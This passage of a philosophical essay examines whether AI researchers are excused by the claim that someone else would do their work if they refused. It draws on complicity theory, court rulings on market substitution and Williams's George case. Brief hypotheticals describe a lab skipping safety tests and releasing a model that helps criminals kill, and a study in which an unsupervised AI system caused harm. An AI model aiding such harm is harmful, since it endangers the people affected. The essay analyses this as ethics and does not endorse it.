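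Ines's case doesn't depend on who wins that debate, because nobody put a chip in her brain and she could have turned the work down. Like Ana, she lacked only the power to prevent the outcome.

Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, defended a principle in 1978 that fits her situation better. He argued that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. On this view, Ines is not responsible for the fact that the world has the method, since the world would have had it anyway, but she can still be responsible for developing it. By the same reasoning, Ana is not responsible for the fact that Victor is dead, but she can be responsible for shooting him. Even if van Inwagen is right, this is a much smaller excuse than people usually want, since few of us would think much better of Ana because of it.

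### Helping without making a difference

So far we have looked back at what Ines did. Someone who hasn't yet taken the job may ask why they should refuse if refusing will save no one.

Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, though people assume otherwise. In Parfit's example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared among wounded men. Perhaps no single pint makes any difference to a man's pain, but it isn't pointless to pour one in. On her account, an act can help if it could be part of what causes the outcome and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in this way.

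The second condition rules out acts that really are superfluous. Another pint can help while the cart is half empty, because the men may go thirsty if too few pints are added, but once the cart is full, any further pint runs down the drain.

We can treat refusals like pints. If Ines and Tom both refuse, the method doesn't appear that day, so Ines's refusal could be part of what prevents the harm. As long as Tom might also refuse, she has a reason to do her part. But we have assumed that Tom is certain to do the work. That makes prevention impossible, so on Nefsky's account Ines's refusal can't help prevent the harm.

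This makes the account most useful against people who only expect someone else to do the work. Even a very good prediction that Tom will take the job normally leaves it possible that he will turn it down. If someone knows that he will take it, Nefsky's account gives them no reason to refuse.

### Not caring enough

*You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) is about blame and includes this example of preemption. Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window because she wants to upset them. Billy also wants the window broken. He sees her throw and walks away satisfied, but if she hadn't thrown, he would have thrown a stone a moment later.

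Roughly, they hold that a person is to blame for an outcome if it is worse than some alternative and happened because that person didn't care enough. "Quality of will" is the usual philosophical term for how much a person cares about others or wishes them ill. Their account covers Suzy only if her ill will caused the window to break, even though it would have broken without her. They give two conditions for being a cause.

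The first is that a chain of actual events has to connect the cause to the effect. Suzy's ill will leads to her throw, the throw to the stone's flight, and the flight to the broken glass. No such chain connects Billy's ill will to the broken glass, because he turned away.

The second is that the cause has to make the outcome more secure, meaning that more would have had to be different for it not to happen. As things were, the window would have survived only if both Suzy and Billy had cared about the couple. If Suzy had cared, only Billy would have had to be different for the window to survive. So her not caring made the breakage more secure, although the window would have broken either way.

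They contrast this with a runaway trolley. Suzy flips a switch that sends it down the left-hand track, because she wants it to kill five people she thinks are on that track. In fact the two tracks rejoin before they reach the five, who would have died either way. She isn't to blame for the deaths, because flipping the switch didn't make them any more secure, though she may be to blame for what she intended.

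People who describe AI as already on its way are, in effect, comparing themselves to Suzy at the switch. The comparison might suit a manager who only decides whether Ines or Tom will do work that someone else has ordered. It doesn't suit Ines, because her replacement would be Tom, who, unlike a trolley, could refuse.

We have assumed that Tom wouldn't in fact refuse. Gunnemyr and Touborg think that when we assign blame, we should still treat it as a relevant possibility that everyone involved cared as much as they should. They defend this with an example in which Ann, Beth and Claire all paint their boats with a cheap, hazardous paint, and a lake's ecosystem collapses. It would have survived if any two of them had switched to a safer paint. Ann says that since the other two didn't care, it didn't matter that she didn't care either.

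Beth and Claire can say the same. If we accept all three defences, nobody's lack of care caused the collapse, which can't be right. The defences also conflict, because Ann treats her own choice as open and Beth's as fixed, while Beth does the reverse. Gunnemyr and Touborg argue that we should judge all three from a single point of view that each of them could accept.

This seems right for people who each use the others as an excuse, as the heads of the five labs did. It is less clearly right for one conscientious person among people who would never change their minds. That person may fairly ask why a possibility that everyone knows won't happen should count against them. The account also treats agents differently from other things. If the backup had been an automated search already scheduled to run that night, it might count as fixed, like the trolley. Ines would then have a better excuse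 than if the backup were Tom, though the people who set up the search would bear some responsibility.

Their account also requires that the person didn't care enough about the harm. This condition distinguishes between two people who could both use the replacement excuse. Suppose one version of Ines learns about Tom only after she has published. She took the job even though she thought her work might be decisive. Tom didn't influence her decision, so it was just luck that he was there.

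In another version of the case, Ines first checked that someone else was ready to take her place. She would have refused otherwise, and she accepted only because refusing would have protected no one. She may care about the victims as much as anyone could ask, and if so, on this account she is a cause of the harm but not to blame for it. The replacement excuse is strongest in her case. Few people who use it have checked as carefully as she did, and anyone who thinks they have can ask themselves whether they would really resign if they learned that nobody would replace them.

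### If only consequences count

A pure consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can reject most of this. On this view, if the world is the same whether or not Ines does the work, doing it is no worse than refusing. The rescuer who saves the arm shows the view's appeal. People who ignore what others will do waste chances to help, which was MacAskill's point about the petrochemical job.

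The consequentialist then has to say the same about Ana, whose shot didn't harm Victor. Most people will think this conclusion is mistaken, and the consequentialist has to explain why without appealing to the effects of her shot.

One explanation is Ana's character. Someone who is willing to kill whenever a backup is present may also kill when there isn't one, so others have good reason to fear her and lock her up. Another is her intention, since people who aim at deaths tend to bring them about. Neither explanation fits Ines very well if she hopes nobody will be harmed and would have refused without Tom.

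It is better to examine her policy. Suppose Ines accepts harmful work whenever she feels certain that somebody else would do it, and she is right nineteen times out of twenty. Nineteen of her decisions do no harm, and the other does all the harm of that piece of work. If each piece of work is equally harmful, her policy does, on average, a twentieth of that harm each time she follows it. She can't answer this objection by saying that she was certain, because she felt just as certain the time she was wrong. If she were right every time, a consequentialist would not have this objection to her policy.

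Ines also had alternatives to refusing in silence. Parfit thinks consequentialists should ask whether they belong to a group that could have produced a better result, and whether they could have persuaded the others to act differently. Even if Tom would certainly have done the work after a silent refusal, he might not have done it if Ines had called him. If a call would have stopped him, her premise that someone else would have done the work holds only when she compares doing it with refusing in silence. She could have prevented the harm by calling, and a consequentialist can blame her for not trying.

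### The same plea in court

Fossil-fuel producers have argued in court for years that if they don't supply the fuel, someone else will. Courts have had to take a position on this argument, although deciding whether to grant permits and issue orders is different from deciding whom to blame.

The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) ruled on Gloucester Resources' plan for an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill, north of Newcastle in Australia. The mine and its coal would have produced greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the mine's life. The company's expert made an argument that lawyers call market substitution. He said that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand for coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and the emissions would be at least as large.

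The chief judge, Brian Preston, gave two kinds of reply. The factual one was that the company hadn't shown the replacement mines would open. Other governments might follow Australia's example and refuse them, and substitution would depend on prices. He cited a 2017 American case, *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management*, in which an appeals court called the assumption of perfect substitution irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. In the terms used earlier, the Bureau had assumed a net loss rate of zero without checking the elasticities.

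Preston also objected to the argument's logic, writing that an unacceptable environmental impact doesn't become acceptable because another development might cause the same impact. He was comparing a definite mine with a "hypothetical and uncertain" one, so he didn't have to decide what would follow if the replacement were certain. His reply therefore isn't a clear rejection of the moral premise.

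His factual reply also has a weak point. He found that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand for this kind of coal, which helped him show that mining wouldn't move abroad and that steelmakers didn't need Rocky Hill. But if those mines would have made up the shortfall, steelmakers would have burned about as much coal without Rocky Hill. That is hard to reconcile with his finding that refusing the mine would prevent "a meaningful amount" of emissions.

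He refused permission mainly because of the mine's effects on planning, the landscape and local people, which he said were reason enough without considering the climate. Still, the ruling broke with a long run of decisions. *Gloucester Resources case*, an Australian environmental lawyer's page about the litigation, calls market substitution the "Drug Dealers Defence" and lists disputes going back to 2005 in which Australian courts or the federal government had accepted some version of it. The company announced in May 2019 that it wouldn't appeal. That September, the state's planning commission rejected the market substitution argument when it turned down another large coal mine, at Bylong.

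A Dutch appeal court later ruled the other way. In 2021 a lower court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, in a case brought by the campaign group Milieudefensie, as AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) recounts. In *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, and said that people can expect more of Shell than of most companies. But it found no scientific consensus on a percentage for an individual company, so it dismissed the claim about the fuel that Shell sells to others.

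The judges then accepted Shell's argument that another supplier would sell the fuel, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. They reasoned that Shell could obey an order by no longer selling oil and gas, but competitors would take its place and emissions wouldn't fall. They considered the possibility that an order might influence other companies too speculative.

A commentator on the law blog Verfassungsblog (2024) saw a conflict with the same court's 2018 decision in *Urgenda*, a case about the Dutch government's climate targets. The government had argued that companies would move to countries with weaker rules, and the judges called this unproven. They also pointed out that if they accepted the government's defence, every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Ann's defence of her paint has the same problem. The commentator allowed that the cases differ, since a trading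 business can pass to a competitor much more easily than an industry can move abroad. That is a good reason to think Shell's sales are more replaceable than Dutch industry, but it doesn't answer the objection that everyone could use the same excuse.

Even so, the Shell ruling helps the replacement excuse less than it might seem. The judges used substitution to decide whether an order would do any good, not to release Shell from its duty. They also distinguished selling fuel from opening new oil and gas fields. They said producers should consider how a larger supply would slow the move away from fossil fuels, and that Shell's planned investments might conflict with its duty, though they didn't have to settle that.

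In a similar case in June 2026, a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to include the emissions from its customers' use of its fuel in its risk management plan, as Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026) explains, but it didn't order any particular cuts. The French judges rejected TotalEnergies' argument that an obligation would be ineffective, according to *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* by Milieudefensie, which isn't neutral. The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's own case against Shell in May 2026. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

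## Taking part in what a group does

The Hague judges thought that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions even if competitors would replace the fuel it stopped selling. One way to explain such a duty is that people are responsible for what they take part in, whatever difference their part makes. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity, whether others carry out the wrong or the participants do it together. If taking part is enough to make someone responsible, the replacement excuse fails even when it is true that someone else would have done the work. Ines still takes part in her lab's work even if Tom would have taken her place.

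### The crews over Dresden

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, developed this view in his book *Complicity* (2000). According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about one of his talks, he starts from two common-sense assumptions: people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. The first is the moral premise of the replacement excuse. But a group can do terrible harm while every member truthfully says that they made no difference to it and could not control whether it happened.

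Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. As Gunnemyr retells it, more than a thousand Allied planes carrying eight thousand crew members took part, and the bombs and the firestorm killed about 35,000 civilians. If any one airman had refused to fly, or had dropped his bombs on empty land outside the city, the firestorm would have been the same. Each could therefore tell the survivors that he had not made them worse off. Yet several deeply regretted what they had done, and others were pleased with it. Both reactions make sense only if the airmen saw the destruction as partly theirs.

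Kutz thinks they were right to see it that way. Under his complicity principle, which Gunnemyr quotes, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong, or in a harm it causes, is accountable for what the other members do. Each participant answers for the whole of what the group does together, regardless of how much difference they made. Glover's principle of divisibility would instead give each airman an equal share of the deaths, about four.

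The principle relies on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. A navigator, for example, plots a course as his part of a bombing raid. Kutz defines people as acting jointly when each intentionally contributes by doing their own part and their ideas of what they are doing overlap enough. The contribution need not be causal, so the navigator takes part even if his plane's bombs all miss.

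Ines likewise develops her method as her part in building the lab's next model. If the lab does wrong in building it, she is accountable for that wrong. Tom's readiness to replace her doesn't change this, just as a reserve crew waiting at the airfield would not have changed the navigator's accountability.

The comparison with Dresden is imperfect, because the crews were sent to burn a city and no lab is trying to cause a catastrophe. Kutz's wording includes harms a group causes as well as wrongs it does, so an unintended harm can count. But if a lab's models haven't yet hurt anyone, its critics need to show that exposing people to the risk is already wrong. They can't show this by pointing out that Ines takes part in the lab's work, because that work may be permissible.

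### The clerk who typed the crew list

Many people who never left the ground also helped with the raid. If taking part is enough to make someone accountable, a clerk who typed the list of crews seems accountable for the same firestorm as the commander who planned it.

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz (2000) treats participation as a "threshold condition". Anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, but the form depends on their position and on who is responding to them. A survivor might reasonably want the commander put on trial but want the clerk only to admit honestly to having helped.

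People who ignore this second step can reach very harsh conclusions. The online comment *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the AI industry would extend the stigma to those who fund the industry, lobby for it or defend it on social media, and calls for the courage to label people evil when they do evil things. But someone who defends a lab online isn't taking part in training its models, and Kutz's principle doesn't imply that all the lab's employees deserve the same condemnation.

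His reply makes the principle much more believable, but it also leaves room for the replacement excuse. A researcher can agree that they are accountable "in some form" and then argue that the form is very mild because they are replaceable. To answer that, we need to explain what makes complicity more or less serious.

### Harms without a shared project

Kutz's principle also seems not to cover people who contribute to the same harm without acting together. He discusses drivers whose air conditioners release CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Suppose American drivers release a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the world's CFC emissions lead to 4,000 extra cases of skin cancer in northern Australia, so about 1,000 cases are due to the American drivers. But the drivers have no common plan, and many never think about Australia.

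Kutz replies that drivers share a way of life that depends on cheap fuel and public subsidies for driving. People who enjoy driving help keep these in place. He hopes that if drivers came to see themselves as participants, as their victims already see them, they would change their habits and accept political solutions.

Gunnemyr objects that this picks out the wrong people. A driver with no air conditioner shares the way of life but releases no CFCs from air conditioning. A hermit who burns coal from an abandoned mine every night for fun shares no way of life with anyone, but still adds to climate change.

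*Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) keeps Kutz's principle but replaces the intention to participate with knowledge, so people are accountable if they knowingly contribute to a harm that results from everyone's contributions. This gives the right answer about the hermit and the driver without an air conditioner. But as Gunnemyr points out, people must contribute in order to knowingly contribute. Lawson therefore needs some account of how one driver contributes to the damage, and the obvious one is causal.

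### Does the help have to help?

John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that complicity always requires causation. He distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong, from accomplices, who contribute to a wrong that a principal commits. If I pay a hitman to shoot my enemy, the hitman is the killer, but I also make a difference by helping to cause the death through what he does.

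An accomplice often seems to make no difference. A burglar who borrows my tools, for example, might have got in without them. Gardner rejects the replacement excuse in the case of an arms dealer who says "If I don't do it, somebody else will". He argues that the dealer has added his own sales to the world and subtracted a competitor's, but can't treat these as cancelling out, because he has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for the competitor's. The dealer may use the competitor's sales to justify his own only if he sold the weapons in order to prevent those sales, and arms dealers hardly ever do.

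A consequentialist will reply that the people shot with the weapons die either way. Gardner's argument doesn't refute this, but it does show that a fact can't justify what someone did if it played no part in their reasons. If Ines took the job for the salary and never thought about Tom, she can't defend her work by pointing to him.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that replacing one wrong with another doesn't amount to causing a wrong. If I give a murderer a red shirt to replace his green one, he kills in red instead of green, but I have done nothing to bring about the killing. Kutz also thinks people can be accomplices even when their help has no effect, as when someone gives a burglar a spare set of tools that the burglar never needs.

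Kutz discusses a New Zealand case from the 1980s, *Larkin v Police*. Larkin said he had overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store, and had decided to stand watch outside without telling them. The court found that the burglary was already over when he arrived, so it convicted him only of helping after the fact. Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice to the burglary, even if he had never needed to shout a warning. In Kutz's view, it is enough that standing watch is the kind of act that could have helped, unlike saying hello to a burglar on his way to a burglary.

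Kutz's larger concern in that paper is the American government lawyers who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture did not apply to many prisoners. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to approve them. He still considers the lawyers morally tainted by the torture, though any of them could have said someone else would have signed.

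This dispute matters less for AI researchers than for lookouts. If the lab used Ines's method, she contributed to the model by both Gardner's standard and Kutz's, and her work counts as a cause under the NESS test. Gardner and Kutz would disagree about her only if her work had no effect, for example because the lab abandoned her project and nobody learned anything from it. Gardner would call this a failed attempt to help, which may be morally wrong but isn't complicity in what the model did. Kutz would say she took part. She had the same intentions as colleagues whose projects succeeded, so it would be strange if she had nothing to answer for, but it would also be strange if the model's victims were as angry with her as with those colleagues.

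### How serious is it?

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer the most detailed answer to the question that Kutz's threshold leaves open. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree and summarise their analysis in a formula. In the version given by *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, it is

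blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- B is how bad the principal's wrong is.
- R is the helper's responsibility for their own act. It depends on how freely they acted, and on whether they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing and that the wrong was a wrong.
- C is the size of the contribution. It includes how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether the helper could have undone it, and what part they had in the planning.
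- S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but acts under threat, so R and the blame are both zero. Someone who freely sells the gang a map of the bank while hoping the robbery will fail has an S of zero but can still deserve blame through the first term.

Replaceability still matters to C, because it affects how essential the help was. A contribution is essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation. It is potentially essential if it is necessary in some, but not all, of the ways the wrong might have happened. In the online summary's example of two assassins, the one who fires is essential and the backup is potentially essential. By the definition, though, the one who fires is also only potentially essential, since the backup would have killed the victim anyway. Ines's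 help is likewise only potentially essential as long as Tom is ready to take her place.

As an example with invented scores, let R be 1, B be 10 and S be 0. If nobody could have replaced Ines and C is 0.8, her blame is 8. If Tom's readiness to replace her lowers C to 0.2, her blame falls to 2. If she also shares the lab's wrongful purpose and S is 3, the totals rise to 11 and 5. Being replaceable lowers her blame by lowering C, but it has no effect on S. C stays above zero because she was still close to the wrong and may have helped to plan it.

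Nobody has a scale for measuring these things, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which factors matter and how they interact. If C is zero, the second term can still be positive, so under the formula alone, a person who shared the purpose but did nothing would get some blame for complicity. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by requiring some contribution before they count anyone as complicit. In their précis of the book, they say the contribution may be causal "or potentially causal", which would include the burglar's spare tools and puts them closer to Kutz than to Gardner.

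Most people seem to judge blame by similar factors. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants read about two people who contributed, one after the other, to a death. They tended to blame the second person more, even though they thought the death was more likely to have happened without him (22.6%) than without the first (14.8%). But they blamed the first person less when they thought the death was more likely to have happened without him. Both closeness to the harm and replaceability therefore affect how people assign blame, whether or not they should.

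Distance from a harm may protect AI developers less than they expect. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI system instructions and left it unsupervised, and the system did harm. Participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the harm as the system that did it.

Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low threshold for complicity. According to a review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, they want people to notice early that they have "a case to answer". A good enough reason may then clear them. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply this to a doctor at a fertility clinic. The clinic advertises expensive extras with little evidence behind them, and its board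 encourages doctors to offer them routinely. The doctor didn't make the policy but knows about it and carries it out. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that the doctor is complicit and must respond meaningfully, for example by challenging the policy, reducing their part in it, or openly justifying that part while raising concerns.

They call the doctor's contribution significant because the clinic relies on doctors to offer most of the extras. But the clinic relies on doctors in general, and could presumably replace any one of them. Frontier labs depend on researchers in the same way. Ines may be hardly essential on her own, but the lab could do nothing if all its researchers left. When Lepora and Goodin's formula is applied to one person at a time, every researcher still gets the discount for being replaceable.

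### Five people and one model

Suppose a frontier lab skips its safety tests to beat a rival and releases a model that helps criminals kill many people. Suppose also that the lab acted wrongly and could have replaced any of the five people in the table. The first column of verdicts follows Kutz, the second Gardner, and the third Lepora and Goodin.

| Person | Did they take part? | Did they contribute causally? | How serious is it? |
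|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who trains the lab's models | Yes | Yes | Serious |
| A safety researcher at the lab | Yes, if her work is part of the release | Only if her work helped the release along | Depends on what her work did |
| An academic who published a faster training method | No | Yes, if the lab used it | Distant, but possibly essential |
| A maintainer of widely used open software | No | Yes, if the lab used it | Slight |
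| A contractor who labels data | Only if he knows what he is part of | Yes, if the lab used his labels | Very slight |

The three views agree about Ines, but how she is responsible depends on which wrong we mean. The criminals are the principals in the killings, and she contributed from a distance. If she helped to plan the reckless release, Lepora and Goodin would call her a co-principal in that wrong. Co-principals share full responsibility, so the reduction in responsibility for replaceable helpers wouldn't apply to her.

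The safety researcher trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If that works, fewer people die. But customers may also prefer a model that does what its makers intend, so the same work can help the lab sell it. The online post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* makes a similar argument about work at such labs. It adds that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, and that managers can assign safety staff work they never signed up for.

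On Kutz's view, she takes part if she means her work as a contribution to the release, even if she thinks the release is rushed. On Gardner's view, it depends on what her work did, so if she only wrote a warning that managers ignored, she contributed nothing to the release. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests that a person can also be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles by which their organisation runs. If her job is to find problems, but managers may overrule her for commercial reasons, there may be something wrong with the job itself, however good her intentions. Even if she is complicit, the deaths she prevents might justify taking part.

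Kutz and Gardner differ most about the academic. She works at a university, wants to publish a good paper, and doesn't intend to take part in the lab's project. On Kutz's principle, she isn't accountable for the model. But suppose an employee of the lab had found the same method and knew no more than she did about how the lab would use it. It is hard to believe that whether someone is responsible at all should depend entirely on who pays their salary, so participation can't be the only basis of responsibility.

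What the academic knew seems more important. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades culpability for AI on the scale that criminal lawyers use, from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Someone who published a training method in 2012 could honestly have had no idea that it might be dangerous. Someone who publishes one now, after the heads of the labs have asked for help in slowing down, would find it hard to say that. *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written by machine learning researchers, warned colleagues that it was naive to think of even purely theoretical work as isolated. The academic also did something she can't undo, which is a factor on Lepora and Goodin's list. And if nobody else was close to finding the method, her contribution may have been more essential than that of an easily replaced employee.

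The maintainer looks after a free library for fast arithmetic, which hospitals, weather forecasters, students and labs use. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people design, build and adapt a computer system that it is hard to tell who should answer for the harm it does. That difficulty doesn't make anyone innocent. The maintainer's better defence is that he offers the same tool to everyone and had no say in what the lab did with it. If the lab asked him for a feature to speed up its next training run, and he wrote it knowing the lab was skipping its tests, he would be responding to the lab's plan and would have far more to answer for on all three views.

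The contractor works through an agency that doesn't tell him who the client is, and he earns a few cents for each pair of answers he compares. He can't intend to do his part in a project he has never heard of. If he finds out about it, he meets Kutz's threshold, but his victims could ask little of him. He knows little about the wrong and may have no other way to earn a living, so R is low in Lepora and Goodin's formula, which reduces both terms. Ines has far more knowledge and choice, so she would be much more to blame even if the lab could replace her just as easily.

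### Is AI research one project?

Whether Kutz's principle makes Ines accountable for one lab's models or for the whole field's depends on which people she is acting with.

If AI research is a single joint project, Ines and Tom are both already part of it. "Someone else would do it" then means "another one of us would do it", which is no better an excuse than one Dresden crew pointing to the next. Researchers at different labs read the same papers, use the same software and move between employers, which is some evidence for this picture. But Ines keeps her method secret from Tom, hopes that his lab will finish second, and doesn't intend her work as a contribution to his model.

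Competitors can still do something together. Runners jointly run a race, though they don't jointly win it. Similarly, researchers at rival labs might be jointly accountable for keeping the race going without being jointly accountable for every model it produces. If so, they can't treat competitive pressure as something outsiders impose on them.

The models themselves are more accurately described as the work of several rival projects. Each lab has its own plans, managers and secrets, and its employees know that they are working on the same thing. Ines is then accountable for her lab's models and not for those of Tom's lab. She isn't excused by the fact that Tom's lab would have released an equally dangerous model, because a different group would have done that.

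A drawback of this picture is that Ines can resign, let the lab replace her, and have no part in whatever it does next, without making anyone safer. Gardner opens his paper with the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a simple courageous man may let the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner himself sympathizes with those who think that preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, whoever commits them. Kutz's principle explains why Ines has something to answer for if she stays, but it doesn't cover what she should do about the others who stay.

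The academic and the maintainer don't belong to either kind of project in any strong sense. They work alongside the labs, much as the drivers used their air conditioners alongside one another. *Being implicated*, an article about guilt, gives an example of how separate failures can add up without a shared plan. Kim repeatedly failed to save money and now can't afford to repair her car. Saving on any one of those occasions would not have covered the repair, but her carelessness still explains why she can't pay. If thousands of people publish faster training methods without thinking about the consequences, their combined carelessness may explain a harm in the same way, even if none of them could have prevented it alone.

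People who have no joint project may also have a duty to start one. The philosopher Virginia Held imagined a man trapped in a collapsed building and slowly bleeding to death. Three passers-by could save him, but each beam takes all three to lift. They argue about which beam to move first until he dies. Although none of them had a reason to pull at a beam alone, they all had a reason to agree on which one to lift first.

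Sterri and Skjelbred argue in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that the most effective way to survive AI may be through workers' movements. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took a step towards such a movement. But Gunnemyr warns that a duty to organise can't replace the reasons that apply to people's own conduct. Someone in a country that bans protest may be unable to join a climate campaign but still have a reason to burn less fuel. One more signature may also seem to make no difference, so a person who accepts the replacement excuse at work can use a version of it to avoid joining a campaign.

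### When nobody seems to be responsible

A group can also do something that all its members think is wrong. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a model passes each of three safety tests, and the lab releases the model if a majority passes it on every test. Each reviewer believes a model should be released only if it passes all three.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
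| Reviewer A | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| Reviewer B | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Reviewer C | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | The lab releases it |

All three think the model is unsafe, and the lab releases it anyway. Each voted honestly, and none could have been sure of stopping the release, because the other two could outvote them on every test. When no individual is responsible for an outcome, philosophers call it a responsibility void.

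According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that group decisions of roughly this kind can avoid both such voids and "fragmentation" only if one person dictates the result. Fragmentation means that responsibility for the outcome is split among different people. Groups that share decisions therefore have to accept some risk that nobody will answer for the whole outcome, though they can reduce it. The lab could have asked the reviewers a fourth question, whether to release the model, and whoever designed the procedure should explain why it didn't.

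Jiang and Naumov describe a simpler void, much like the replacement excuse. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. They decide at the same time, and both dump the pollutant. Suppose a factory is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish would live, whatever the other did. Neither could have, so neither is responsible. Together they could have saved the fish, so we can hold them responsible as a group, but they may then blame each other.

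Now suppose that factory A decides first and factory B knows what it chose. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does, so B isn't responsible. By the same definition, A isn't responsible either, because it couldn't have guaranteed that the fish would live when B might have killed them. But by not dumping, A could have guaranteed that B would be responsible if the fish died, since B would have had the last chance to save them. Jiang and Naumov call A "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is accountable. They also prove that if the fish die, at least one factory is responsible at some level, however many factories decide in turn.

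If Ines refuses the work before Tom has decided, she may not prevent the harm, but Tom can no longer say that it would have happened without him. If she accepts, she uses that excuse herself and also gives it to Tom. This is a reason to refuse, though it won't comfort the victims much. The responsibility void depends on the demanding definition of responsibility. If we ask instead whose waste was in the river, or who took part in releasing the model, we can name people in both cases.

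## Staying because the replacement would be worse

People who are responsible for their part in a reckless project may still have had a good reason to take part. One reason researchers at frontier labs give is that someone less careful would replace them if they left. This is a justification rather than the replacement excuse, because they are claiming that their work makes things better. If they are right about the facts, researchers who resign are the ones who need to justify their choice.

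### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973) contains the best-known example. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the work will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples about it and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

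Suppose the rival would complete ten projects a year and George only six. If George accepts, there are four fewer weapons projects a year and his family has an income. If only consequences count, he should clearly take the job.

Williams doubted that this was the right answer. George would be carrying out six weapons projects a year himself, against a conviction that may be among his deepest. Consequentialists hold him as responsible for the ten projects he lets his rival do as for the six he does, so his conviction becomes only one small consideration among many. Williams thought this turned George into a channel that takes in everybody's aims and puts out whichever decision gives the best total. He called it an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and their own convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard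 Williams*, in much of his work he tried to explain how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

A consequentialist can try to defend George's refusal by counting effects that the story leaves out. God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, a set of notes for an ethics course, lists two kinds, the psychological effects of a choice and the precedent it sets. For example, George might be so miserable in the laboratory that his family ends up worse off. Williams found this unconvincing because, if taking the job is right, George's misery about it is irrational by the consequentialist's own standard, and it would be odd to let an irrational feeling decide whether he takes it.

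The usual objection to Williams is that George protects his integrity at the expense of the people the four extra weapons will hurt. Williams answered this a few years later in an essay on moral self-indulgence. People are self-indulgent if they are motivated by the thought of themselves as someone who refuses such work, but George may be thinking only about what these weapons do to people.

That clears George of vanity, but the victims can still complain. Integrity seems a good reason not to blame George if he refuses, but a weaker reason to tell him he must refuse. It also applies only to people who seriously object to the work. A capabilities researcher who loves the job and occasionally worries about it gives up much less by staying than George would by taking his job.

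George also does good in an unusual way, by getting less done than his rival would. An employee who tried this at a frontier lab would have to hide it or risk losing the job. Researchers who say their replacement would be worse usually mean that the replacement would work just as fast but less carefully, skipping a safety test or ignoring a warning sign. That difference matters only if careful people at the lab can change what the lab does.

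### One resignation and one reply

George refuses in private, so his refusal can't persuade anyone. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, announced his to a very large audience on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry after three years there and at OpenAI. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He didn't call their safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

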